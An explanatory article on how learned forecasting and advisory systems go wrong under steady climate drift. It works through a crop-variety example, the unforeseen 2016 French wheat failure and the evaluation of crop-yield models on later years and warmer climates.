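# AI decision systems under steady environmental change: recognizing outdated training data and acting with caution

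## What steady drift is and why it misleads a learner

Steady drift is a change in a process that continues in one direction, as climate warming has since the mid-1970s. It causes trouble for any system that learns from past records to advise or act on the coming season, such as software that recommends a seed variety, forecasts the onset of a monsoon or sets the premium on a crop insurance policy. When conditions keep moving the same way, the system errs in a direction that anyone who knew about the drift could have predicted, and adding more old records makes the error worse.

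Learning from records assumes stationarity, meaning that the process that produces the data does not change over time. A stationary climate can still vary widely from year to year, but the probabilities stay the same. A harvest from forty years ago is therefore as informative about next year as the latest one, and a longer record always gives a better estimate. Engineers across the developed world designed dams and flood defences on this assumption. Hydrologists argued at length about whether engineers could keep doing so, and *On critiques of “Stationarity is dead”* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015) responds to critics who thought it premature or misconceived to declare the assumption dead.

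### Kinds of change

Suppose a model predicts yield from inputs such as rainfall, temperature and soil. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and outcome stays as it was: hot summers become common, but a summer of a given heat still costs the same amount of grain. Concept drift is a change in the relation, for instance because a new strain of fungus lowers the yield that a given summer produces. In the notation of *CaDrift* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial data streams, covariate shift alters $P(X)$ and leaves $P(y \mid X)$ alone, and concept drift alters $P(y \mid X)$. (Many papers use "concept drift" for both and call a change in the relation "real" drift.)

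A warming climate can cause either covariate shift or concept drift, depending on the model's inputs. If they include temperature, warming causes covariate shift. If they include only soil and variety, the same inputs give smaller harvests each decade, which is concept drift, even though the plant's biology has not changed. Detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes typically requires labels, meaning the true outcomes used to check predictions, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out. Concept drift is therefore harder to notice, especially on a farm, which supplies only one label per crop per year.

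The timing of a change matters as much. An abrupt change, such as the opening of an irrigation canal, makes the old records useless, but its date is known or can be discovered, and clean new records accumulate afterward. Han, Huang and Wang (2024) work through this case in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*. If nothing has changed during the last K periods, the error of an average over those periods shrinks as K grows. Recurring change brings old conditions back. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses the seasons as its example, and a learner that has kept last winter's data can use it again when winter returns.

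Papers on data streams call steady drift "incremental drift" and describe it as a slight change at every time step. Even the most recent data come from conditions slightly different from today's, and earlier conditions do not return. Steady drift is also hard to handle with the usual tools. Its intermediate steps may not be statistically significant, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), and the benchmarking framework just mentioned acknowledges that incremental drift is relevant but focuses on changes between two distinct states.

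Steady drift misleads a learner because it pushes the errors in one direction. Ordinary noise puts some years above the true level and others below it, so the errors largely cancel in an average. Under a steady decline, every past year was better than the coming one will be, so apart from noise, every record overstates the coming year, and so does their average. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, derive this for a running average that gradually discounts older data: if the drift has constant speed, the average settles at a fixed distance, called the lag, behind the truth.

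The US Climate Prediction Center's forecast for the winter of 1997–98 was too cold in the western United States. Its forecasters concluded that the cold bias came entirely from failing to allow for a warming climate, according to *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends* (Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues, 2007).

### An adviser and two varieties

For example, a software adviser might recommend one of two crop varieties to a farm each year. Variety A has an expected yield of 8.0 tonnes per hectare (t/ha) in year 0, which falls by 0.05 t/ha a year as summers warm. Variety B, a hardy one, has a constant expected yield of 7.0 t/ha. Weather makes the actual yields of both vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.5 t/ha, independently from year to year. The expected yields are equal in year 20, and after that B is the better choice. The adviser has access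 only to the harvest records, not to any of these figures.

A's decline takes ten years to match the effect of one ordinary year's weather, so a farmer could easily miss it. It is still fast by climatic standards. Livezey and colleagues found that normal seasonal temperature or rainfall in many US regions had moved by one to three standard deviations of the yearly noise over thirty years. A loses three standard deviations in thirty years, which is at the top of that range.

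### How far back to look

The simplest forecast of A's next yield is the mean of its last W harvests. The stretch of recent data that a learner uses, ignoring everything older, is its window, and W is the window's length. Counted back from the coming season, the harvests in the window are 1, 2, and so on up to W years old, so their average age is (W+1)/2 years. A yielded v more for each year of age, where v is the yearly fall. The mean is therefore too high by v(W+1)/2, and this is the lag. The noise in the mean has variance s²/W, where s is the standard deviation of a single year. Squaring the lag and adding the variance gives the expected squared error:

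$$\left(\frac{v(W+1)}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{W}$$

As W increases, the lag term grows and the noise term shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives W²(W+1) = 2(s/v)². For v = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the right side is 200 and W is about 5.5 years. The best whole number is six, but five is almost as good.

The table compares windows of several lengths, with results in t/ha. "Typical error" is the square root of the expected squared error, measured against A's true expected yield in the coming year. That year's weather adds its own error of 0.5, which no method can remove. The last column is for a different forecast, which fits a straight line to the same harvests and extends it by one year.

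| Years used | Lag of the mean | Noise in the mean | Typical error of the mean | Typical error of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The mean of thirty years of data is nearly three times as far off as the mean of six, and almost all of its error is lag. A statistician who mistook the thirty harvests for a stationary sample would still think the mean was precise, with a standard error of about 0.12 t/ha, when it is 0.78 t/ha too high.

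Leaving noise aside, an adviser that compares the thirty-year mean of A with B's 7.0 keeps recommending A until year 35, which is fifteen years too long, and the farm loses a total of 6 t/ha over that time. This loss, measured against always taking the best action at the time, is called regret. With a six-year window, the switch comes three years late and the loss is 0.3 t/ha. The farm also gets little warning. The six-year forecast is higher than the actual harvest in about 63 years out of 100, compared with 50 for an unbiased forecast. That difference is a weak signal for a drift detector, a program that raises an alarm when a data stream changes.

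By the formula, halving the best window to three years raises the typical error from 0.27 to 0.31, and doubling it to twelve raises it to 0.36. When in doubt, it is therefore better to err on the short side, at least when the noise is independent from year to year. If a good year tends to follow a good year, each extra harvest adds less new information and the best window lengthens a little. For a trend as steep as A's, Livezey and colleagues put it at 6.2 years with independent noise and 7.6 years when successive years have a correlation of 0.5. (Their figure differs slightly from the one above because their formula targets the last year of the window, not the year after it.) They also stress that the trend part of the error is "systematic, not random".

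For windows of more than a few years, the best length is roughly proportional to (s/v) to the power 2/3. Han and colleagues get the same exponent from the weaker assumption that the mean moves by no more than a fixed amount per period, in either direction. The error then grows with the cube root of that amount, and no method can improve on this rate. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (Singh, 2026) gives a matching law for regression models whose coefficients drift. Under this law, drift that is eight times slower allows a window only four times as long and only halves the error.

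All this requires knowing v, which the adviser doesn't. Han and colleagues choose the window from the data by comparing the mean over each window with the means over shorter ones, subtracting the difference that noise could explain, and treating the rest as a sign of lag. They prove that the chosen window does as well as the best one, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Those factors matter little with thousands of observations but a good deal with a farm's thirty harvests. For variety A, the thirty-year mean exceeds the six-year mean by 0.60 t/ha on average, more than three times the noise in that difference, so the adviser can use the records to rule out the thirty-year window. The twelve-year and six-year means differ by only 0.15 t/ha, with noise of 0.14, so the adviser could not distinguish between those two windows.

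Weather services have been slower to shorten the window. By international convention, their climate "normals", the baselines for judging whether a month is warm or wet, are thirty-year averages. Proietti and Giovannelli (2025), in *On the Estimation of Climate Normals and Anomalies*, quote the World Meteorological Organization's explanation that thirty years was about all the data available when it first made the recommendation, so the choice had little to do with balancing lag against noise. They note that as the climate warms, these normals fall below current temperatures. The US weather agency NOAA acknowledges in its *Supplemental Monthly Temperature Normals* that other definitions may work better given the observed warming, and offers users seven to compare.

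### Following the trend

A window limits the lag but doesn't remove it. To remove it, the adviser has to estimate the drift and project it forward. But with a single observation from each period, the error due to drift "cannot be estimated from the data", according to *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024). This is true when the drift may take any form, but not once the adviser assumes a shape, usually a straight line.

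If A's decline is linear, a least-squares line through N harvests has no lag. Its forecast for the next year is right on average, with variance s²(4N+2)/(N(N−1)). With thirty harvests, the typical error is 0.19 t/ha, compared with 0.78 for the mean of the same thirty and 0.27 for the best mean of any length. Old data are useful again, because a harvest from thirty years ago helps to estimate the slope. With only six harvests, the slope is so uncertain that the typical error is 0.47, and the line needs about sixteen to beat the six-year mean.

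The adviser can also use an estimate between the mean and the fitted line. Proietti and Giovannelli show that the plain average is the best estimate when there is no trend but is biased when there is one. Correcting for the trend reduces the bias but adds variance, so they apply only part of the correction and choose how much by minimising the expected squared error. In the running example with twelve harvests, the mean has a typical error of 0.36 and the full line 0.31, while adding half of the fitted trend to the mean reduces the error to 0.26. However, the best fraction depends on the true slope, which the adviser also has to estimate.

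A fitted line can mislead when the trend changes. Suppose A's decline stops after the first twenty of the thirty years, perhaps because breeders have improved the seed. Ten years later the line still slopes down and predicts a yield 0.24 t/ha too low. Its typical error is now 0.30, while the six-year mean, with no drift left inside its window, has a typical error of 0.20. If the rate of decline instead doubles for those last ten years, the line's prediction is 0.24 too high. The line is still more accurate than the six-year mean, but overestimating A's yield is the kind of error that hurts the farm.

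The records alone may not show which of these has happened. Livezey and colleagues give two examples from US winters, one from the Sierra Nevada and the Californian desert and one from north-central Montana, where temperatures rose and then seemed to level off for about twenty years. The levelling could have been noise, much of it from El Niño, or a real local change, and they could not rule out either. They advise taking the shape of the trend from outside knowledge where possible and never fitting a line to an arbitrary stretch of data. Their own model, which they call a hinge, stays flat from 1940 to 1975 and then changes at a constant rate, because large-scale warming behaved roughly like that. The flat part fixes where the slope begins. If the noise is independent from year to year, the hinge keeps the typical error below half a standard deviation for forecasts up to 14 years ahead,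 compared with 7 years for a straight line fitted to thirty years of data. If successive years have a correlation of 0.3, those limits fall to 4 years for the hinge and 1 year for the straight line.

### What an adviser can do about it

Forgetting old data and following the trend can both improve the forecast. Forgetting requires no theory of the drift, but it leaves the forecast with noise and some lag. Following the trend can do much better, but it requires extrapolation, which means predicting for conditions outside the range of the training data. The choice between them depends on how much reason there is, apart from the past data, to expect the trend to continue.

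Even with a well-chosen window, the adviser will often make the wrong decision. In year 25 A's expected yield has fallen to 6.75, yet noise and lag together still put its six-year mean above B's 7.0 about 36% of the time. The adviser can also keep the forecast but choose a safer action. B is a natural fallback action, meaning a default whose results are acceptable and well understood. Its yields have not drifted, so its thirty-year mean is off by only about 0.09 t/ha. But an adviser that switches to B in year 15 gives up 0.25 t/ha that year, and a little less each year until the two varieties are level.

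The remaining option is to defer, passing the decision to a person or another system. For the farm, this might be an agronomist who has heard that the seed company changed its breeding line, or who has seen A fail in a hotter district to the south. But someone who had only the same thirty harvests to look at would face the same lag and noise.

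## The French wheat harvest of 2016

France grows more wheat than any other country in the European Union, and in 2016 it had its worst wheat yield in thirty years. No public forecast came close to predicting the size of the loss. A very warm December followed by a very wet spring caused it. Climate warming makes such Decembers more likely, but the wet spring seems to have been bad luck.

France's average wheat yield in 2016 was 5.4 t/ha, 30% below that of the previous five years, according to Ben-Ari (2020), in *Climate Extremes and Their Implications for Impact and Risk Assessment*. *Causes and implications of the unforeseen 2016 extreme yield loss* (Ben-Ari, Boé and colleagues, 2018), the most detailed account of the weather, covers the 27 northern departments (administrative districts) that grow about two thirds of the country's wheat. Yields there were 27.7% below the long-term trend,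 and every department lost at least 17%. The region's worst previous loss since 1959 was about 16%, in the 1976 drought. The region's 2016 harvest was about 8 million tonnes below the usual 24.5 million, and the failure cost France's trade balance about $2.3 billion.

### How the forecasts are made

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the main public system, known as MARS (Monitoring Agricultural Resources). According to the Centre's *Crop monitoring and yield forecasting*, MARS uses satellite images, weather observations and forecasts, a crop growth model, farm statistics and expert judgement. The crop model is process-based, meaning it consists of equations for how plants grow. A statistical model relates the crop model's output and the other data to past yields, and an analyst for each country reviews the result.

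From January to April, the forecast rests mainly on the yield trend or a moving average, so it contains little information about the current crop, according to Zachow, Aleksovska and colleagues in *Evaluating the added value of subseasonal weather forecasts*. In May, the analysts start to use the season's growing conditions, but they are reluctant to lower a forecast while the crop could still recover. For France, the May forecasts from 2007 to 2024 had larger squared errors than a constant forecast of the average yield for those years would have had.

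In late July 2016 the MARS forecast for French wheat was 7.23 t/ha, almost 2 t/ha too high. The analysts knew about the rain. Their bulletin describes saturated soils and exceptionally little sunlight, yet it lowers the forecast only "to average levels" (quoted by the grain-market blogger Nogger, 2016, in *EU Grains Lower On Better Than Feared Yield Estimates*). Ben-Ari and colleagues suggest that forecasters were optimistic because the crop had looked lush at the end of winter and experts trusted fungicides to control disease. Farmers had started harvesting by mid-July, and the first sign of trouble was a map of the yields they were reporting on Twitter. Within days of the bulletin, a private consultancy estimated 5.5 t/ha, as Nogger (2016) reported in *EU Grains Consolidate Despite More Negative Estimates On France*.

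The 7.23 figure was close to the five-year average. Because it covers so few years, such an average lags only slightly behind yields that decline slowly, as variety A's do, but it gives no warning of a single disastrous year.

### A warm December and a wet spring

In all 27 departments, December 2015 was the warmest December in a record that starts in 1958. It had very few cold days (days with a maximum between 0 and 10 °C). May 2016 averaged 4.4 mm of rain a day, more than any May since 1959, and June had record-low sunlight.

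Forecasting models did not account for the warm December, partly because of the years they were trained on. Drought and heat caused the best-known bad harvests, in 1976 and 2003. Ben-Ari and colleagues think these cases may have made losses with more complicated causes harder to notice.

The forecasting models, both process-based and statistical, also did not account for flooding or for disease, the likely link between the warm December and the poor harvest. Winter wheat needs a period of cold, called vernalization, before it can flower, but a shortage of cold probably did little direct harm. Most French varieties need about 40 suitable days, and they had had them by the end of winter despite the warm December. Spring wheat, which needs no cold, also lost about 20%. Ben-Ari and colleagues think it more plausible that the mild weather let parasites and fungi build up over the winter, and that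 the wet spring then spread them.

### A model fitted afterwards

Could a statistical model have given a warning? To find out, Ben-Ari and colleagues took the yields of each department from 1959 to 2016 and marked the years that fell more than 10% below trend ("severe" losses) or more than 15% ("extreme" losses). They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an event from a set of variables. From a long list of monthly and seasonal weather variables they kept four: cold days in December, rain in November, rain in spring (April to July) and minimum temperature in June. In outline, the model is

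$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 R + b_3 CR + \dots$$

where p is the probability of a loss, C the number of cold days in December and R the spring rainfall. The product CR allows the effect of a warm December to depend on the spring that follows. With average spring rain, a fall from 20 cold days to 10 raises the probability of a severe loss from 0.12 to 0.20. If the spring is one standard deviation wetter than average, the probability with 10 cold days is 0.51. A regression without the product term would have to give December the same weight whatever the spring was like, and since most springs are not very wet, that weight would be small.

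Ben-Ari and colleagues then re-estimated the coefficients without 2016 and applied the model to that year's weather. The estimated probability of an extreme loss rose from the usual 7.7% to an average of 71%, and the odds, p/(1−p), were 35 times the usual odds. These figures are shaky, because a separate model put the probability of a severe loss at only 46%. Every extreme loss is also a severe one, so the two estimates can't both be right.

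Ben-Ari and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic weakness in the test, which is that they chose the variables using data that included 2016. Seven climate variables over a ten-month season give seventy monthly candidates, not counting seasonal averages or products. Extreme losses are rare in the earlier record, and neighbouring departments tend to have them in the same years, so there are only a few separate bad seasons to learn from. With so many candidates and so few bad seasons, anyone who knows what was odd about 2016 can easily find variables that single it out. A fairer test would repeat the whole search on data ending in 2015 and check whether December warmth was still among the best variables.

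Still, the coefficients in this test came entirely from earlier years, so the older records held some sign that a warm December followed by a wet spring is bad for wheat. The closest match to 2016 was the 2007 season, which also brought severe losses. But before 2016, forecasters had little reason to look for the pattern.

### How much of it was drift

To see whether such weather is becoming more common, Ben-Ari and colleagues used simulations from 13 climate models. In the 1950s, about 2% of years had a December with as few cold days as December 2015. That share is now about 6% and reaches about 12% by 2100 even if the world cuts emissions sharply. With very high emissions, a December like that becomes normal by 2070. Spring rain shows no clear trend.

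Pfleiderer, Jézéquel and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating compound weather extremes responsible for critical crop failure*, found no correlation between December temperature and rain the following spring. They estimate that a spring as wet as that of 2016 comes once in 17 years. If the two are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the combination a yearly chance of about one in 850 in the 1950s, one in 280 now and one in 140 by 2100. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different studies and the second covers total spring rain, not the record May. On these figures, warming had tripled the risk by 2016, but such a harvest was still very unlikely. The 57 earlier harvests would probably not include an example for a model to learn from.

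The size of the drift is uncertain. Pfleiderer and colleagues estimated that a December like that of 2015 occurs once in 4,000 years, a yearly chance of 0.025%, which is far below 6%. They fitted a single distribution to the number of cold days in each December from 1950 to 2018, which assumes a stationary climate, and they found no trend in those numbers. However, an event that rare has less than a 2% chance of appearing in 69 years of data, so their distribution probably underestimates how often very warm Decembers occur.

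The number of cold days may also have shown no trend because December days in northern France typically reach about 6 °C, near the middle of the range that counts as cold. A little warming pushes some days above 10 °C but lifts others from below freezing into the range, so the total can stay much the same. The average daily maximum in December did rise, by 0.2 °C per decade, but a forecaster who tracked only cold days would have missed this.

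### What happened to the grain

In *The extreme 2016 wheat yield failure in France*, Nóia Júnior, Deswarte and colleagues (2023) used field trials at eight research stations to work out how the weather damaged the crop. They fitted regression models to grain number and grain size, then replaced one factor at a time, such as sunlight at flowering, with its value from other years between 2014 and 2019. The change in the estimate gave that factor's share of the loss.

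| Cause | Stage of growth | Share of the yield loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too little sunlight | Flowering | 31% |
| Waterlogged soil, which starves roots of oxygen | Grain filling | 26% |
| Heavy rain, probably damaging the flowers | Flowering | 19% |
| Fungal leaf diseases | Grain filling | 11% |
| Ear blight, another fungal disease | Grain filling | 10% |
| Unexplained | | 3% |

The plants grew about as much as usual until they flowered in late May and early June, so anyone judging the crop by its growth until then would have seen nothing wrong.

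By this accounting, rain and cloud directly caused about three quarters of the loss. The warm winter matters mainly through the leaf diseases, so it looks much less important than in the model of Ben-Ari and colleagues. The shares are approximate because heavy rain and low sunlight occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and because fungicides on the trial plots may have limited the damage from disease. Nóia Júnior and colleagues also ran a process-based crop model calibrated on other years. It overestimated the 2016 yield, as they expected, because it has no equations for waterlogging, flower damage or disease.

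The outlook for harvests like this one is less clear than for warm Decembers. Nóia Júnior and colleagues projected that, under very high emissions, extremely low yields would be five times as frequent by the end of the century, mostly because of disease. *Past and future wheat yield losses in France's breadbasket* (Nóia-Júnior, Martre and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much the same team, found a smaller increase, from 5% of years to about 9%. It used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, trained on yields from 1980 to 2019. When the team included the boost to plant growth from extra carbon dioxide, the extreme years disappeared from the projections, though they caution that nobody yet understands how this boost interacts with flooding and disease.

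The causes of loss also shift in that study. Under very high emissions, the average yearly loss from heat grows from 50 to 90 kg/ha by 2100, while the loss from flooding during grain filling falls from 120 to 90 kg/ha. A forecaster who responded to 2016 by watching only for wet springs would be preparing for a danger that may be shrinking. The model reproduced the 2016 failure well, but the main test held out only one location at a time, so the model had already been trained on 2016 data from the other seven locations.

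### What a forecaster could have noticed in January

People noticed the warm December. The Western Producer's *Belated cold spell to benefit French crops* (2016), published on 14 January, describes traders' fears that the plants were so far advanced that a cold snap would harm them. That month's MARS bulletin attributed possible frost damage in eastern Europe partly to the mild weather, which had left crops less hardy, as Nogger (2016) reported in *EU Grains Rise, MARS Sees Some Weather Damage, Russia's Next Move Mulled*. People were worried about frost, a familiar danger, so they saw the seasonable cold due in France in mid-January as good news.

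A cautious forecaster could also have found, without any theory about fungi, that December's weather lay outside the range of the data behind the forecast. The sensible response would have been to keep the central forecast and widen the range around it, because in January it was unclear whether the mild weather would raise or lower yields. Four years later, after another very mild start to winter, the Joint Research Centre's *JRC MARS Bulletin Vol. 28 No 1* (2020) noted that late-sown crops had had more time to establish themselves, and judged it "still too early to assess" how the warmth would affect yields.

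The forecaster could not have foreseen the rain, because December's weather did not help predict it and weather forecasts for Europe have little skill beyond a month. Only about one spring in six is at least a standard deviation wetter than average, so a forecaster who predicted a bad harvest after every very warm December would usually have been wrong.

A better opportunity came in June, when the record May rain was already known and much of the wheat had flowered under heavy cloud. Yet on 21 June, Reuters' *West Europe set for big wheat crop but French worries persist* reported that analysts had cut their expectations for France but still predicted a big western European harvest.

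Better weather forecasts alone would not have been enough to predict the 2016 loss. Zachow and colleagues gave a statistical model the actual weather for the four weeks after each May forecast, and it still missed the loss. Rainfall in those weeks was more than two standard deviations above normal, and the 17 other years in the training data contained nothing like it. Their method, Gaussian process regression, produces a range of possible answers that normally widens when the inputs are unlike the training data, but they used only the central estimate.

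## Crop-yield models tested on later years and warmer climates

The forecasts for France failed in a year unlike any in their training data. Published yield models often look much more reliable than that, partly because of how researchers test them. Researchers usually set aside a random fifth or tenth of the records, fit the model to the rest and compare its predictions with the records they set aside. The model may therefore predict a harvest from 2011 after training on the 2012 harvest and on the neighbours' harvests from 2011, neither of which a real forecaster would have had in 2011.

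### Why randomly mixed data flatter a model

Most of these tests report R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant prediction:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here y is the recorded yield, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the yields in the test. A perfect model scores 1, a model only as accurate as predicting ȳ every time scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because nobody knows ȳ in advance. Predicting the historical average scores below 0 once yields have drifted away from it.

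In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case from their own work. They trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, on 414 rows of Pakistan's national wheat and maize yields. The model had an R² of 0.994 with a random split, but −0.20 on the same rows when they held out whole years. They found that the temperature file had nine readings for each year, so after it was merged with the yields, each of 46 harvests appeared nine times. The random split put copies of the same harvest in both the training and test sets, so the model could predict the test yields by memorization. Without the copies, the random-split R² was 0.54.

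Random splits can also overstate a model's accuracy when every row is a separate harvest, because most of the variation in yield is between places. Asif and colleagues found that district accounts for 85% of the variance in wheat yields from 36 Punjab districts over 13 seasons, and season for 7%. A forecast that gives each district its own past average has an R² of 0.83, even on held-out seasons, but contains no information about whether the coming season will be good or bad. Farmers already know which districts are fertile, so for a decision about next year, a better measure is how well the model predicts each district's departures from its own average.

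### Stricter tests

Holding out one whole year at a time keeps other harvests from the same season out of the training data. But it leaves training years on both sides of the held-out year, so the average error hides the model's lag behind the trend. Suppose the adviser tests the thirty-year mean of variety A by predicting each harvest from the mean of the other 29. The predictions are too low for the early years and too high for the late ones, and the errors average zero. Yet the thirty-year mean is 0.78 t/ha too high for the coming year.

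A forward test, which predicts each year only from the years before it, exposes the problem. If the adviser predicts each of the last twenty harvests from the mean of all earlier harvests, the predictions are about 0.5 t/ha too high on average. The choice of test can also change which model looks best. In Pakistan's national data, a random forest that included the calendar year as an input had a typical error of 0.14 t/ha when predicting single missing years, compared with 0.24 t/ha for a straight line fitted to each crop's yields. In the forward test, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.33 t/ha for the random forest and 0.32 t/ha for the straight line.

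Forward tests put models with many inputs at a disadvantage, because the early forecasts are based on few years of data. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* (2026) describes one such test for Sierra Leone, covering 2018 to 2024. XGBoost with satellite climate data alone had an R² of 0.54. Adding 35 inputs from past crop statistics lowered it to −0.19, worse than repeating last year's yield. Seven test years are too few to rank models with confidence, but the extra inputs made every model worse.

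A forward test covers only the drift that has already happened. A tester can imitate a warmer future by holding out the hottest seasons and training on the cooler ones. Tests on extreme years are similar. *VITA* (2025), which introduces a neural network of the same name, holds out the five years between 2000 and 2018 in which yields departed most from their recent average. These include the drought year of 2012 but also 2004 and 2009, which had record harvests, so the test measures how well a model predicts yields in unusual years generally, rather than in hot years specifically.

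Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026), in *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*, trained models on US corn yields from 1980 to 2011 and tested them on 2012, a drought year. VITA, which was first trained on weather data from across the Americas, had an R² of 0.56. Lasso, a linear regression that drops weak inputs, scored 0.41, and a random forest scored 0.14. When they instead trained lasso on 80% of the 2012 counties and tested it on the other 20%, it scored 0.79. Training on harvests from the drought year therefore improved predictions greatly, and a random split would have put some of those harvests in the training data. All the models also used the season's actual weather, whereas a real forecast would depend on weather predictions, which have their own biases.

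### US counties and German districts

*A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction* (Chakravarty, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It compares two neural networks on corn and soybean yields in more than 1,200 US counties. GNN-RNN passes information between neighbouring counties and then processes the years in sequence, while MMST-ViT combines satellite images with weather data. Both models were trained on data from 2017 to 2021 and predicted yields for 2022.

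The table gives the typical error, in bushels per acre, when training and test counties came from the same farming region. Ten bushels per acre is about 0.63 t/ha of corn or 0.67 t/ha of soybeans.

| Region | Corn, GNN-RNN | Corn, MMST-ViT | Soybeans, GNN-RNN | Soybeans, MMST-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland | 22.7 | 33.4 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| Northern Great Plains | 21.7 | 43.6 | 7.1 | 11.3 |
| Northern Crescent | 24.4 | 37.9 | 7.3 | 14.5 |
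| Eastern Uplands | 26.7 | 26.1 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Southern Seaboard | 25.1 | 35.5 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Mississippi Portal | 31.0 | 41.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Prairie Gateway | 42.9 | 42.8 | 11.7 | 24.5 |

GNN-RNN was more accurate than MMST-ViT in 11 of the 14 comparisons, although it trained in 14 minutes and MMST-ViT took more than 31 hours. Both models had their worst or nearly worst results in the Prairie Gateway, the hot and dry southern plains.

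Chakravarty then trained the models on some regions and tested them on another, still for 2022. Many versions of both models had a negative R², which means that predicting the region's average 2022 yield for every county would have been more accurate. Some versions' predictions were negatively correlated with actual yields, so they tended to be higher for counties with lower yields.

This failure comes from a change of region, not drift over time. The test year is the same whether the training counties are inside or outside the region, so comparing the two isolates the effect of place. For corn in the Northern Great Plains, GNN-RNN's error rose from 21.7 to 32.1 bushels when the training counties were in three regions farther south. In the Eastern Uplands, training elsewhere added only about one bushel. The Prairie Gateway is difficult partly because many farms there irrigate and the weather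 data don't include irrigation, so a model trained in a rain-fed region overestimates the damage from a dry spell. Such regional differences would exist even if the climate never changed. The test also provides little evidence about steady drift within a region, because five years are too few to show a climate trend and 2022 is only one year's weather.

*Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield* (Baatz, 2025) tested two tree methods and two neural networks on winter wheat yields in German districts. One test used a random tenth of the records from 2000 to 2022. The other used the same districts in two years excluded from training: 2004, when yields were high, and 2018, when they were low. All four methods had a positive R² on the random records, but each had versions with a negative R² on the two excluded years. Few versions beat a simple reference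 model whose only input was the district's average yield.

The study also examined SHAP values, a common way to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Models that failed on the held-out years still produced plausible lists of important inputs, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a model will predict later years accurately.

The German result shows how hard it is to predict an unusual season, but it doesn't test drift either. The training data came from both before and after the held-out years, and Baatz had already removed the long-term yield trend, which a forecaster has to project.

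### Simulated harvests as a known truth

Researchers can't use real harvest records to test a statistical yield model in a climate that hasn't occurred yet, so some simulate harvests with a process-based crop model. They fit the statistical model to part of the simulated record and test it on the rest, which can cover a century of past weather or a much warmer future.

In *A data-driven method for identifying climate drivers of agricultural yield failure*, Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2026) used two crop models, pDSSAT and LPJmL, to simulate US maize from 1902 to 2016. They trained on the first 30% of seasons, up to 1937, and tested on the remaining 79 years. They also excluded everything south of 35°N from the training data. They counted a yield as a failure if it fell below the 10th percentile of the training years at that location.

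Sweet and colleagues' method starts with thousands of candidate weather measures, such as average rainfall over a randomly chosen stretch of the season. It keeps those that help to predict failures in blocks of years left out of the fit, merges similar ones and puts the ten that recur most often into a logistic regression. Testing on other years is meant to separate measures that affect the crop from coincidences. Because the harvests are simulated, the researchers could check the selected measures against the inputs each crop model uses. Neither model uses relative humidity, for example, and the final regressions left it out even though failures are more common in dry air. But when the researchers removed the trend from the pDSSAT yields, specific humidity, which that model doesn't use either, appeared in 97 of 100 repeats.

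The regressions did well. The correlation between the predicted and actual share of locations with a failure each year was between 0.75 and 0.91, and it was higher in the unseen south than in the north. Accuracy did not decline over the decades. (A correlation alone could not show this, since it stays the same if every prediction is too low by a fixed amount, but other scores that do penalise such errors held up as well.)

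Sweet and colleagues suggest that differences between places helped. The hottest season ever in Minnesota may be ordinary in Missouri, so a model trained on both already has examples of it. The test was also milder than its length suggests, because growing-season temperatures rose until the late 1930s, when the training period ended, then fell before rising again. The simulation also had no new varieties, pests or farming methods, so the weather's effect on the plant stayed the same as the weather changed, which makes this covariate shift without concept drift.

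Covariate shift alone can still make a model fail if the climate changes enough. *The ability of simple statistical models to accurately capture changes*, an undated summary of a project involving Haynes Stephens, Elisabeth Moyer and others, describes regressions of a type that economists and agronomists often use to project yields. Regressions fitted to simulated harvests in the historical climate matched those harvests closely, but under strong warming they predicted losses twice as large as those in the simulation. A regression also fitted to harvests from all the warming scenarios reproduced the losses accurately. The regression was therefore flexible enough to capture the losses, but fitting it only to historical data had produced the wrong response to heat.

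According to the summary, the error comes from a difference between weather and climate. Comparing hot years with cool years in one climate does not show how yields would change if every year became hotter. A likely reason is that hot summers also tend to be dry, so a regression attributes some drought damage to heat. A longer record from the same climate would not help, because it would contain the same correlation between heat and drought.

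Princeton University's *How will crops fare under climate change?* (2013) quotes larger projected yield losses for maize and wheat in South Africa from statistical models (28 to 30%) than from process-based ones (10 to 19%).

### How models behave outside their data

A decision tree divides its training data at thresholds, such as a mean summer temperature of 24 °C, and predicts the average yield of the records in each final group. Every summer above the highest threshold gets the same prediction, however hot it is. Random forests and XGBoost combine many trees, so their predictions also level off. If a tree has the year as an input and its last group holds the six latest harvests of variety A, its forecast is the mean of those six years. That forecast is 0.18 t/ha too high for the coming year, and the error grows by 0.05 t/ha each year until someone retrains the tree.

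Flattening may explain why the tree methods did badly in the 2012 drought, when linear methods such as lasso did better. But R² doesn't show the direction of the errors, so those scores can't confirm this explanation.

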